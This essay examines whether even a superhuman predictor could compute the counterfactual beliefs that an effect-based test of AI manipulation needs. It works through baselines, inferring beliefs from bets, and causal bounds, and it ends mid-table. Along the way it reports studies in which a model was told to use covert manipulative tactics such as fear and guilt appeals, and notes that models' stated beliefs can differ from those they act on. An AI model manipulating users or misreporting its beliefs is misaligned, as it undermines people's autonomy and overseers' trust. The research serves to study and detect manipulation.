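# Whether a superhuman predictor can reliably compute what a listener would otherwise have believed

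## What an effect-based test of manipulation asks a predictor to compute

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from coercion, which works by force or threat, and from rational persuasion, which works by reasons and evidence. Examples include guilt trips, nagging and misleading half-truths. AI researchers study manipulation because chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks what a person sees next in a feed) can change what people believe, sometimes without anybody planning it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often reserve the word for influence that serves a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest argument that leads people to endorse their new beliefs authentically. Researchers disagree about how to draw that line in practice.

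An effect-based test counts a message as manipulative if it leaves the listener (the person whose beliefs it may change) believing something other than what they would have believed in a chosen comparison situation, the baseline. What they would have believed there is the counterfactual belief. For most baselines nobody ever observes this belief, so somebody has to compute it. The obvious candidate is a predictor, a system that forecasts a listener's beliefs or behaviour. A predictor is superhuman if it does this better than any person could, and it is an evaluator if it judges whether messages were manipulative. Whether even a superhuman predictor could compute counterfactual beliefs reliably depends a good deal on the baseline.

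### Aim and effect

Many definitions of manipulation depend on the speaker's aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys several. For Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Robert Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them, so a failed attempt still counts. Anne Barnhill's account concerns the effect on the target, who actually falls short of those ideals, usually against her own interest. Switching from Mills's definition to Barnhill's therefore means investigating the listener instead of the speaker.

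AI systems complicate the first investigation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows two versions of a web page to random visitors and keeps whichever works better. A designer who wanted only a good website can end up with an exploitative one that nobody intended. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a way to train a system so that it has no incentive to change a user's preferences, but point out that the system may still change them as a side effect.

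Dropping intent altogether from the definition of manipulation also has a drawback, because the definition would then cover a system that stumbled once on some covert, harmful behaviour while trying actions more or less at random. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, while noting that there is no consensus on how to measure an AI system's intent.

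European law uses both an intent test and an effect test. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies when the distortion leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it already depends on a counterfactual. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* confirm that intent is sufficient for the ban but not necessary. Under the guidelines, the effect need only be likely, and authorities normally consider an "average" individual in the targeted group. They may consider specific individuals where that standard doesn't work, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised. That exception could matter a great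 deal for assistants that tailor every reply to one user.

Experimental evidence also suggests that a speaker's methods are a poor guide to results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue for assigned positions with members of the public. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without that instruction. In the conversations about public policy, an AI judge found tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of the model's responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet the two groups of participants did not differ significantly in how often their beliefs changed. An evaluator that measured effects would therefore have rated the two conditions similarly, despite the large difference in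 how often the model used the tactics.

### The test as a subtraction

A credence is how strongly a person believes a statement, as a number from 0 to 1. With that, the effect-based test is a subtraction and a comparison:

shift = (credence after the message) − (credence under the baseline)

The message counts as manipulative if the shift exceeds some threshold. A threshold is needed because almost any remark moves a listener slightly; the Commission's guidelines likewise exclude minor influence, without giving a number. If the evaluator counts only shifts in the direction the speaker wanted, it has to know what the speaker wanted, which reintroduces part of the aim-based test. Counting shifts in either direction avoids this, but also catches clumsy messages that backfired.

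Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant whether switching her mortgage will save her money. Her credence that it will is 0.40 before the reply and 0.70 afterwards. The reply's effect on her credence depends on which of five baselines the evaluator subtracts from 0.70.

The simplest is her earlier belief, the 0.40 she started from. Experimenters routinely use it because they can ask people before and after. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The study measures belief shift as the rating after the conversation minus the rating before it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants without the interface moved 15.30 points on average towards the chatbot's goal, and those with it moved 3.30.

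A second baseline is what Ana would believe by now if the assistant had sent no message. Suppose this is 0.45, because she would have kept thinking about it and perhaps looked up a rate or two.

The evaluator can instead ask what she would have believed after a different honest message, such as a neutral summary of the fees and interest rates. Her credence might then be 0.60. Akbulut and colleagues come close to this design, since their control group read static information cards instead of talking to the model. But each set of cards favoured one side, so the study compared the model with other persuasive material.

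The fourth baseline is what Ana would believe if she knew every relevant fact about both mortgages and had time to digest them. This belief is, say, 0.75 rather than 1, because future interest rates remain uncertain.

The last is whether Ana, looking back next year with a clear view of how the assistant influenced her, would endorse the change in her belief. The answer is not a credence, so the table has no figure for it. To get one, the evaluator would also have to ask what credence she would then think had been right for her at the time.

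| Baseline | Ana's credence under it | Shift, given 0.70 after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier belief | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| No message | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| Neutral summary | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Full information | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| Later endorsement | not yet fixed | not yet fixed |

With a threshold of 0.20, the assistant counts as manipulating Ana in the first two rows but not in the next two. Nothing about Ana, the assistant or the mortgage differs between the rows. The full rise of 0.30 is made up of 0.05 that would have happened anyway, 0.15 that any fair summary would have added, and 0.10 that came from this reply. People who disagree about whether the assistant did anything wrong may disagree only about which of these amounts to blame it for.

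The negative number means that the reply left Ana slightly more doubtful than full information would have. Silence would have left her much more doubtful, at 0.45 against 0.75. An assistant designed to keep its influence small should therefore talk to her if the baseline is full information, but keep quiet if the baseline is no message. Akbulut and colleagues' health experiment had a similar result. Participants who talked to a model that hadn't been instructed to manipulate them were less likely to strengthen their initial preference than those who read the cards. The model may well have moved some of them, but it moved them less than the cards did.

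### Why the baseline is not a technical detail

Discussion of baselines comes largely from work on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system causes while pursuing some other task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a badly chosen baseline creates bad incentives, and that "doing nothing" is hard to define. If an agent is driving a car, doing nothing at the wheel means a crash, so an agent penalized only for departing from that outcome could cause the same damage without penalty. Following the road would be a more sensible default, but no obvious equivalent works for every task.

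The test has the same gap in Ana's case. Suppose that, had the assistant stayed silent, a mortgage broker would have called that evening with an equally slanted pitch and brought her to 0.70. The no-message shift is then zero, and the assistant passes the test because someone else was waiting to mislead her. That result seems intuitively wrong, even though it follows from the test as written.

 Correction: that last sentence is garbled and should read, "Most people would still say that the assistant manipulated her."

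Carroll, Chan and colleagues start from the definition that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it, and ask what "without it" should mean for an AI system that changes people. They argue that the person's initial state is a poor baseline because it makes every significant change suspect. People change without being manipulated, and many changes are good, as when a news recommender updates its readers' beliefs. In Ana's case, this baseline would make even the neutral summary suspect, since it would have moved her by 0.20 from where she began.

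The usual fix is to compare people with how they would have changed "naturally". *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) approximates natural change with a recommender that picks items at random. Farquhar and colleagues offer designers three options: simulate a default policy they trust, assume a rule for how people's preferences change, or hold those preferences fixed at a starting value. In their simulation, which assumes that users grow more interested in whatever they see, even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, so a random baseline can include a recommender's influence.

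Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that calling a change "natural" hides value judgements inside design choices. Natural change might make users more polarised, or push them to the political left or right, and it is not clear why an evaluator should protect that outcome. It is also unclear whether having no recommender means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Ana's 0.45 has the same problem, because "no message" could mean that she goes to bed, searches the web or rings her bank. A predictor can estimate her credence in each case, but greater intelligence will not help it work out which case the definition refers to.

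### Comparing the belief with the truth

One could instead check whether the message moved Ana closer to the truth, which requires facts about mortgages but not about what she would otherwise have thought. If switching will save her money, her credence moved from 0.60 away from the truth to 0.30 away.

It is a different test, though, because manipulation can produce a true belief. The assistant might have invented a deadline to frighten Ana into a conclusion that happens to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. People can also manipulate with true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues imagine someone who keeps another person off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. An honest adviser with an outdated rate table can give Ana a false belief without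 manipulating her.

### What a superhuman predictor has, and what it lacks

Applying the test to Ana raises three questions: what she believes now, what she would have believed under the baseline, and whether anyone can check the answer. Even the 0.70 for her present belief is inferred from what she says and does. A predictor could estimate that belief almost perfectly and still have no way to show that 0.45 is a better estimate of her counterfactual belief than 0.55.

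"Superhuman" should be read generously here, to mean that the predictor has as much computation as the task can use, better statistical and psychological judgement than any person, and very large records, such as the past messages and purchases of Ana and of millions of people like her. Its errors may still be large, since a system can beat every human forecaster at a task on which all of them do poorly. It also lacks data that no one can collect. Including small errors or such data in the definition would settle the question by stipulation.

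Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a model to simulate users, using interaction histories from an artificial environment. It predicted preferences about as well as a method that knew the true rules by which those preferences changed. They could check this only because they had built the users themselves; a real person's internal preferences can never be observed directly from interactions. They also considered a more ambitious baseline, a user who could take in all available content and choose freely from it, but set it aside as impractical because "we can never get data from such hypothetical users". A stronger model would not provide that data either. Once Ana has read the assistant's reply, nobody can observe what she would have believed that evening without it, so any estimate has to rely on other people, other occasions or assumptions.

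## Inferring what a listener believes from what they say and do

The effect-based test subtracts a baseline credence from Ana's credence after the assistant's reply, 0.70. An evaluator has to infer even that 0.70 from what she says and does, such as asking for a second quote or typing "sounds good". If the evaluator gets it wrong, the calculated shift will be wrong under every baseline.

Working backwards is hard because people's choices depend both on how likely they think an outcome is and on how much they would care about it. Suppose a researcher offers Ana either £100 if switching her mortgage turns out to save her money, or £100 if it turns out not to, and she is indifferent between the two. Write p for her credence that switching saves money. Her indifference means that

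p × (value of £100 if switching saves money) = (1 − p) × (value of £100 if it doesn't)

If £100 is worth the same to her whether or not switching was a mistake, p is 0.5. But she may well be shorter of money if it was a mistake. If £100 would then be worth three times as much to her, the same behaviour gives p = 3(1 − p), so her credence is 0.75.

### From bets to beliefs

The idea of inferring beliefs from bets goes back to Frank Ramsey (1931) and Leonard Savage (1954). *Subjective inference* (2025) states the conditions compactly. Every event has a security that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, the person prefers $1 to nothing, and the researcher sees how she ranks the securities when they are free. If she prefers the security on rain tomorrow to the one on a train strike, she thinks rain is more likely. To measure her credence in rain, the researcher can compare the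 rain security with a gamble at known odds, such as a ticket that pays $1 if a ball drawn at random from an urn is red, where 70 of the 100 balls are red. If she is indifferent between the two, her credence in rain is 0.70.

This works only if a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility, where a state is a way the world might turn out and utility is the value a person puts on an outcome. Without it, as Tsakas (2023) explains in *Belief identification by proxy*, a person whose real credence is p makes exactly the same choices as someone with any other credence q strictly between 0 and 1 who values outcomes differently. The value of whatever she would receive if the statement is true has to be multiplied by p/q, and the value of whatever she would receive if it is false by (1 − p)/(1 − q). So even a complete record of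 how Ana would choose between every possible pair of bets on her mortgage would not determine her credence, however clever the analyst.

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) recounts that Savage told the economist Robert Aumann the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". Some theorists have denied that it is a problem, because the rival combinations of credence and value all predict the same bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about house prices wants to know what the expert thinks, not whether the expert will buy a house. Someone judging manipulation likewise needs to know what the listener believes, and a predictor could forecast every bet Ana makes correctly and still credit her with a belief she doesn't hold.

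With real data, beliefs and utilities are hard to separate even when separating them is theoretically possible. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which uses decisions by language models as its example, fits a statistical model in which beliefs and utilities are multiplied, so a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave the predicted choices almost unchanged. The paper finds that choices under uncertainty carry little information for separating the two at realistic sample sizes, though it doesn't claim that they are strictly inseparable.

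### The wife's insurance

Tsakas illustrates both the problem and his solution with one example. A man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. Buying it would leave her $90,000 better off if he stays paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, so her credence in recovery is 0.90.

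But she loves her husband, and money is worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. In the story, her actual credence in his recovery is only 0.10, so her indifference implies that a dollar is worth 81 times more to her if he recovers than if he doesn't. The ratio is extreme and chosen for illustration, but her insurance decision is consistent with it.

The solution is to ask her about something else, which Tsakas calls a proxy. The husband enters a clinical trial with a 50% chance of receiving a promising new drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. His wife knows the odds but not which he got. Once his health is settled, she no longer cares which it was, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo. A researcher can therefore use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, first supposing that he recovers and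 then supposing that he doesn't. Say the answers are 0.80 and 0.40. Her overall credence that he got the drug has to be 0.50, because she knows the odds. Writing r for her credence in recovery,

0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50

which gives r = 0.25 and fills in the rest of her beliefs:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

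The 0.25 is too high because the trial itself has improved his chances. Before anybody mentioned a trial, she believed what she would believe if he were on the placebo, which is 0.05 divided by 0.50, or 0.10.

For this to work, the wife must have no stake in the drug once she knows how her husband is, which rules out a drug with unpleasant side effects. Some result of the proxy, such as the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must also accept the announced odds. Finally, she must think that the drug makes a difference, since otherwise her two answers would be equal and the equation would have no unique solution. If we assume she has no other stake in the drug, her choices can confirm that she thinks it matters. Evidence may sometimes refute the other conditions but can never verify them. Tsakas argues that they are much easier to believe than the assumption they replace,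 and that a researcher has many proxies to choose from. For example, the researcher could instead tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan.

The result is also fairly sensitive to the wife's exact answer. If she had answered 0.45 instead of 0.40, her calculated credence in recovery would have been about 0.06, and if she had answered 0.35, it would have been about 0.13.

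A researcher could probably do something similar with Ana by telling her that a forecast about her mortgage came either from an analyst or from a coin toss. The test would need her cooperation, and it would measure what she believes now. Nobody can run it afterwards from a chat log, or run it on an Ana who never received the assistant's reply.

### When a change of values looks like a change of belief

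Suppose that Ana's credence that switching will save money is 0.50, and that £100 is worth the same to her whether or not it does. The assistant's reply emphasizes how miserable it would be to run short of cash after a bad switch, but gives her no new reason to think that switching will or won't save money. As a result, £100 after a bad switch is now worth three times as much to her. A researcher who offers her bets finds that she wants £300 if switching saves money to match £100 if it doesn't. On the usual assumption that money is worth the same to her in both cases, the researcher infers that her credence is now 0.25. The evaluator reports a shift of −0.25, which is past the 0.20 threshold, even though her credence is still 0.50.

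An evaluator can just as easily miss a real change in belief. If the reply raises her credence from 0.50 to 0.75 and also triples the value she places on money after a bad switch, she stays indifferent between the two £100 bets, so the evaluator reports no change.

The first error matters even if frightening Ana about money is manipulative, as it may be. That is a different accusation, and a fair summary of fees and interest rates would do little to undo the effect of frightening her. An honest message can also change what people care about, for instance by reminding Ana that she plans to retire early. A test that can't tell values from beliefs would treat the effect of that reminder as a change in her view of the facts.

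### Goals and mistakes

The examples of Ana and the wife assumed that both choose sensibly, given what they believe and want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, biases included. They also assume that the observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, which is about the most one could assume of a superhuman predictor.

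Even so, any reward function fits the behaviour given a suitable planner, because we can always choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person wants. If Ana never gets round to switching, she may think it won't save money, or she may think it will and keep putting off the paperwork. She may also want to waste money and be planning rationally to do so. Most people would dismiss that last explanation at once, but they would need more than her behaviour to justify that.

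Preferring the simplest explanation does not reliably identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway. In another, she wants at every moment whatever she is about to do. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we take a sensible account of Ana, reverse everything she wants, and make her planner aim for the worst result instead of the best, the new account predicts the same behavior and its program is hardly longer.

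These results hold for programming languages that the two researchers consider reasonable, since one could always design a language in which the sensible account has a very short name. The researchers only conjecture, with supporting arguments, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about opposite goals does not depend on this conjecture.

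Armstrong and Mindermann focus mainly on goals, but they count false beliefs among the ways people fall short of rationality. An observer who can't determine how Ana's goals lead to her actions therefore can't determine her beliefs either. The paper also sketches a definition of manipulation, under which an AI system manipulates people if it pushes them into situations where their behaviour serves their own goals very badly. To apply that definition, an observer would first have to know those goals.

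### Assumptions, experiments and questions

People judge each other's beliefs and goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as evidence that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. An evaluator could adopt them, and a predictor trained on enough human conversation might do so very well. But judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and a person may change her mind about them after hearing an argument, so the evaluator's verdict would depend partly on whose judgement it adopted.

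In some settings the extra assumption is easy to accept. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, discusses tennis servers. A server wants to win the point, so her choice of serve reveals something about where she expects to win it. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares people with ChatGPT on a task where they choose between two cages, A and B, on limited evidence. Because it assumes that the reward for a correct answer is known, it can recover beliefs from the choices alone. Some randomness in the choices helps, because a subject who always picks the cage she thinks more likely reveals only whether her credence in A is above one half. If her choices vary, how often she picks A also shows how far her credence is from one half.

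Ana's mortgage differs from the tennis example because she may want lower payments, certainty, or simply no more forms, and the evaluator doesn't know how much each matters to her. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) deals with this kind of ambiguity by listing the possible errors in advance. Volunteers saw an agent choose where to eat and wrote explanations of its behaviour, mostly citing false beliefs or preferences, and less often inconsistency over time. A computer model that allowed for each of these possibilities produced the same top three explanations. So a machine can reproduce human interpretations when it starts with the right list of possible explanations, but agreement with volunteers can't show whether those interpretations are correct.

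Varied experiments help too, but how much depends on what one assumes about the person. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards of someone who chooses optimally. But if the person may be irrational in unknown ways, even an unlimited number of environments may not be enough, according to Armstrong and Mindermann. In their recommender study, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues made the optimistic assumption that a given rule connects users' preferences to their choices.

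An observer can't always infer a rational agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even when the agent's goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work on its current patients. Doctors now want to use it on patients whose blood pressure has been altered by a second drug. Two different internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done so far. Under one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%, while under the other the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer of the AI's past behaviour can't tell which model it has, so they can't tell which treatment it believes is better for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in other cases an observer can rule out some of the agent's choices.

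Direct questions can reveal beliefs that don't show in behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) describes a neural network that learned to predict what simulated agents would do by watching them. Beliefs that the agents did not soon act on were hard to infer, so the researchers also trained the network on what the agents would report about the world if asked.

What people report may differ from the beliefs they act on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a way to check for this in language models without knowing their goals. Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 60% for each of a thousand patients, but recommends treatment much more often for those who later turn out to be ill. It must be using information that the 60% leaves out, so the 60% can't be the belief it acts on. A model that passes the check may still be misreporting. The check also needs many cases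 with known answers, so it can't be applied to Ana, who has only one mortgage.

### Defining belief by behaviour

Another option is to define belief as a pattern of behaviour, which leaves nothing hidden to infer. Researchers who study AI deception do this with structural causal games, which are diagrams of who knows what, who decides what and who gains. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines an agent as believing a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

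Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. A second player, the target, sees this move and then decides whether to attack, which benefits the target only if the signaller is weak. The signaller always defends, so the target never attacks. When the signaller happens to be weak, the target counts as falsely believing that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would have if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak.

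"Would have attacked" is a counterfactual, and no record of the game contains that attack because the target never sees weakness. Sahbane and colleagues can work out what the target would have done because they wrote the rules and the payoffs. For Ana, the evaluator would need to know what she would have done if she had learned for certain that switching would lose her money. So under this definition, the evaluator needs a counterfactual about her behaviour just to establish what she believes now, before choosing any baseline.

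This definition is also coarse. With the payoffs in the war game, the target holds back whenever it thinks strength is more likely than weakness. A message that lowered its credence in strength from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change what it does, so the definition would detect no effect. Different payoffs would move the cut-off, so the changes it detects depend partly on the target's values. And if Ana's contract forbids her to switch, and nothing else she does depends on whether switching would save money, then under this definition she has no belief about it, though most people would say that she could have one.

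### What people report about their own beliefs

Asking Ana for her credence would be simpler, but she may not have a settled one to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people's answers to policy questions change so much over time that a large share of the public seems to have no meaningful view. Christopher Achen later blamed ambiguous questions, and argued that correcting for measurement error reveals more stable attitudes. If that is true of Ana, better questions would bring an evaluator closer to her credence. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and build an answer from whichever ones come to mind when somebody asks. In that case the question partly produces Ana's answer, and there may be no fact about whether her credence is 0.65 or 0.70.

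Someone who says they are very confident may not have a settled belief. *Measuring Misperceptions* (Graham, 2023) found that even people who reported being 100% certain of falsehoods, on subjects such as climate change and vaccine side effects, often gave different answers when asked again later.

The tool used to measure beliefs can affect the results. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people set a slider from 0% to 100% before and after reading an AI's response. The researchers wanted participants to take a stance, so they did not allow 50%, and even people with no view had to start by leaning one way. For statements of opinion, the slider measured agreement rather than probability. A surprisingly large number of answers moved away from the AI's position, often because the participant had misread which side the AI was on. An evaluator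 who looked only at the slider might conclude that the AI's arguments had backfired.

Asking Ana to recall her earlier belief is worse, because long-term studies suggest that people tend to remember their earlier attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. If her credence rose from 0.40 to 0.70, next week she might remember starting at 0.60, and her shift would appear to be 0.10 instead of 0.30.

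Pollsters often ask people how a piece of information changed their minds. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) tested this question against randomised experiments, in which only some respondents saw the information. They also tried asking people for their present attitude and then for the answer they would have given without the information. An evaluator would like to ask Ana almost exactly the same thing.

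One item concerned Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. In the experiment, however, the accusation cut Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats' support (0.02 points). Many Democrats had apparently used the direct question to say that they disliked Cornish, whom they would have disliked without the accusation. Across the items, letting people state their overall opinion first reduced the share who reported any change by about 10 percentage points.

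When people instead estimated what they would otherwise have thought, the implied effects were −0.49 for Democrats and −1.07 for Republicans, which was closer but still well off. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual question in 3. Graham and Coppock originally described those three wrong-direction estimates as too small to distinguish from zero. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* corrects this, reporting that the Democrats' estimate for Cornish was clearly different from zero. In 6 of the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimates differed significantly from the experimental ones. The other 14 are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because most of the items came from a survey of only 417 people, and real differences are hard to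 detect in small groups.

These comparisons all use averages. If half of a group guesses too high and the other half too low by the same amount, the average is correct even though everyone in the group is wrong. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the answers as people's beliefs about how the information affected them, not as measurements of the effect. A superhuman predictor might well estimate Ana's counterfactual belief better than she can, but her own estimate is too unreliable to use for checking the predictor's.

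### Looking inside

If behaviour and reports aren't enough, one could try to read beliefs from whatever produces them. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't reveal how harmful or fair an AI system believes its decisions to be. They argue that this strengthens the case for designing and inferring the system's world model, the internal picture of causes and effects that guides its choices. Engineers can at least examine the inside of an AI system.

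Their argument does not carry over easily to Ana. Somebody would first have to establish which activity in her brain corresponds to a credence of 0.70 and which to 0.60, and would presumably have to learn that from what people say and do, which is ambiguous. Even a perfect scan would measure only her current credence, after the assistant's reply. It could not measure what she would have believed without the reply, because that is not a state of her brain.

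## Why data about what happened does not settle what would have happened

Nobody can observe what Ana would have believed without the assistant's reply, so an evaluator has to estimate it from other people and other occasions. The estimate requires assumptions, and more data can replace only some of them.

### Three kinds of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three kinds. The first kind is about association, or which things tend to occur together. An example is how many of the people who received a reply like Ana's now think that switching will save them money. Researchers could answer this with the assistant's logs and a survey, but people who ask about switching may already lean towards it, so a high figure wouldn't show that the reply had any effect.

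Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody acted. For example, what would people like Ana believe on average if the assistant sent them this reply, and what would they believe if it sent nothing? A randomised experiment can answer both questions because chance decides who gets the reply.

Counterfactual questions are about how a past event would have turned out if something had been different. Ana read the reply, and her credence is now 0.70. No experiment can show what it would be if she hadn't read it, because she can't go through the same evening twice.

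The effect-based test can involve either of the last two kinds of question, depending on when it is applied. Before the assistant speaks, an evaluator can forecast what listeners with Ana's known features would believe after each possible reply, which is a question of intervention. Judging the effect on Ana afterwards is a counterfactual question, and the evaluator can then also use her response as evidence. She may have reached 0.70 because she trusts the assistant more than most people do, in which case her belief would have been much lower if it had said nothing. Or she may already have been close to 0.70. The earlier forecast averages over both sorts of people, so repeating it afterwards would not answer the counterfactual question about Ana.

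### Computing a counterfactual

Pearl answers counterfactual questions with a structural causal model, a set of exact rules for how a situation unfolds. As Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define it in *Counterfactual harm*, the model has observable variables, such as the message and Ana's credence, and hidden variables for everything else that makes a difference, with a probability for each value the hidden variables might take. A diagram shows which variables directly affect which, and each observable variable has a rule that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. All the uncertainty lies in the hidden variables, because their values and the rules together determine every observable variable.

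A very simple model of Ana might be

credence = b + k × t

where b is what she would think by now on her own, t is her trust in the assistant, from 0 to 1, and k is the pull of the message. Let k be 0.5 for the reply she got, 0.3 for a neutral summary and 0 for no message. Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer her hidden state from what happened. If her earlier messages suggest that b is 0.45, then a credence of 0.70 means that t is 0.5.
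2. Change the message. Set k to 0 for silence or 0.3 for the summary, and leave b and t alone, because the question is about the same Ana on the same evening.
3. Predict again. The model gives 0.45 for silence and 0.60 for the summary.

The first step is harder than the arithmetic. If b were 0.55 and t were 0.3, the reply would also have brought her to 0.70. Silence would then have left her at 0.55, so the shift would be 0.15, below the threshold of 0.20, instead of 0.25. Her answer after reading the reply fits both accounts equally well. Other records might favour one account. If they don't settle which is right, the evaluator can give each a probability and average the results. The rule is also an assumption, and another rule that fits the same records might give a third answer.

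### What an experiment leaves open

We can work out how much an experiment settles without assuming any particular rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that each person either believes a claim or doesn't. Of the people who receive a message making the claim, 60% believe it afterwards, compared with 40% of those who don't receive the message. The experiment is large and has no flaws, so these percentages are exact.

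The average effect is 20 percentage points. But that figure is the share of people whom the message brings to believe minus the share whom it puts off, and the experiment reveals only the difference. The results fit either of these populations, and many in between:

| How a person responds | Few people affected | Many people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Believes only with the message | 20% | 60% |
| Believes only without it | 0% | 40% |
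| Believes either way | 40% | 0% |
| Believes neither way | 40% | 0% |

In both populations, 60% believe with the message and 40% without it. Running the experiment on a billion people wouldn't help, since each of them would still be in only one group.

Tian and Pearl (2000, reposted 2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits for any such experiment. If p is the rate of belief with the message and q the rate without it, then

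max(0, p − q) ≤ share who believe only because of the message ≤ min(p, 1 − q)

which here gives 20% to 60%. They also proved that nobody can narrow this range without further data or assumptions.

The same reasoning applies to a single participant who heard the message and believes it. She belongs to the 60% who believe with the message. Between 20 and 60 of every 60 such people would not have believed without it, so the chance that she is one of them is between one third and 1. Tian and Pearl call this chance the probability of necessity. They note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure to something more than doubled the risk of a disease, since the probability of necessity must then be above one half. The message in this experiment raised the rate of belief by a factor of only 1.5, so an evaluator that had to show that the participant "more likely than not" believes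 because of the message couldn't do so from these results, even though it might well be true.

The answers become exact if we assume monotonicity, meaning that the message never stops anyone from believing what they would otherwise have believed. Then exactly 20% believe because of the message, and the participant's probability of necessity is exactly one third. Monotonicity may be a reasonable assumption for a vaccine or a poison, but it is risky for persuasion because people sometimes react against a message when they feel pressured.

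Data about what happened cannot confirm what a listener would otherwise have believed. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) faced a similar problem in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, which studies software that makes an expert choose an answer from a shortlist. They wanted to know how often the software would lead experts to a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. They could calculate this exactly by assuming that an expert who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list containing it. But no experiment can verify that assumption, because it compares one person's answers to the same case under two different lists. Experiments can test a weaker assumption, that experts do at least as well on average with the shorter list, but it gives only a range for how often the software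 causes this harm.

### What better prediction buys

A better predictor knows more about each listener. Suppose that half of the people in the experiment are first-time borrowers and the other half have switched mortgages before. Among the first-time borrowers, 90% believe with the message and 20% without it. The message backfires among the experienced ones, of whom 30% believe with it and 60% without it. The averages are still 60% with the message and 40% without it.

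Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'*, describes the general method: calculate the limits within each group, then combine them.

| | Believe with message | Believe without it | Believe only because of it | Probability of necessity |
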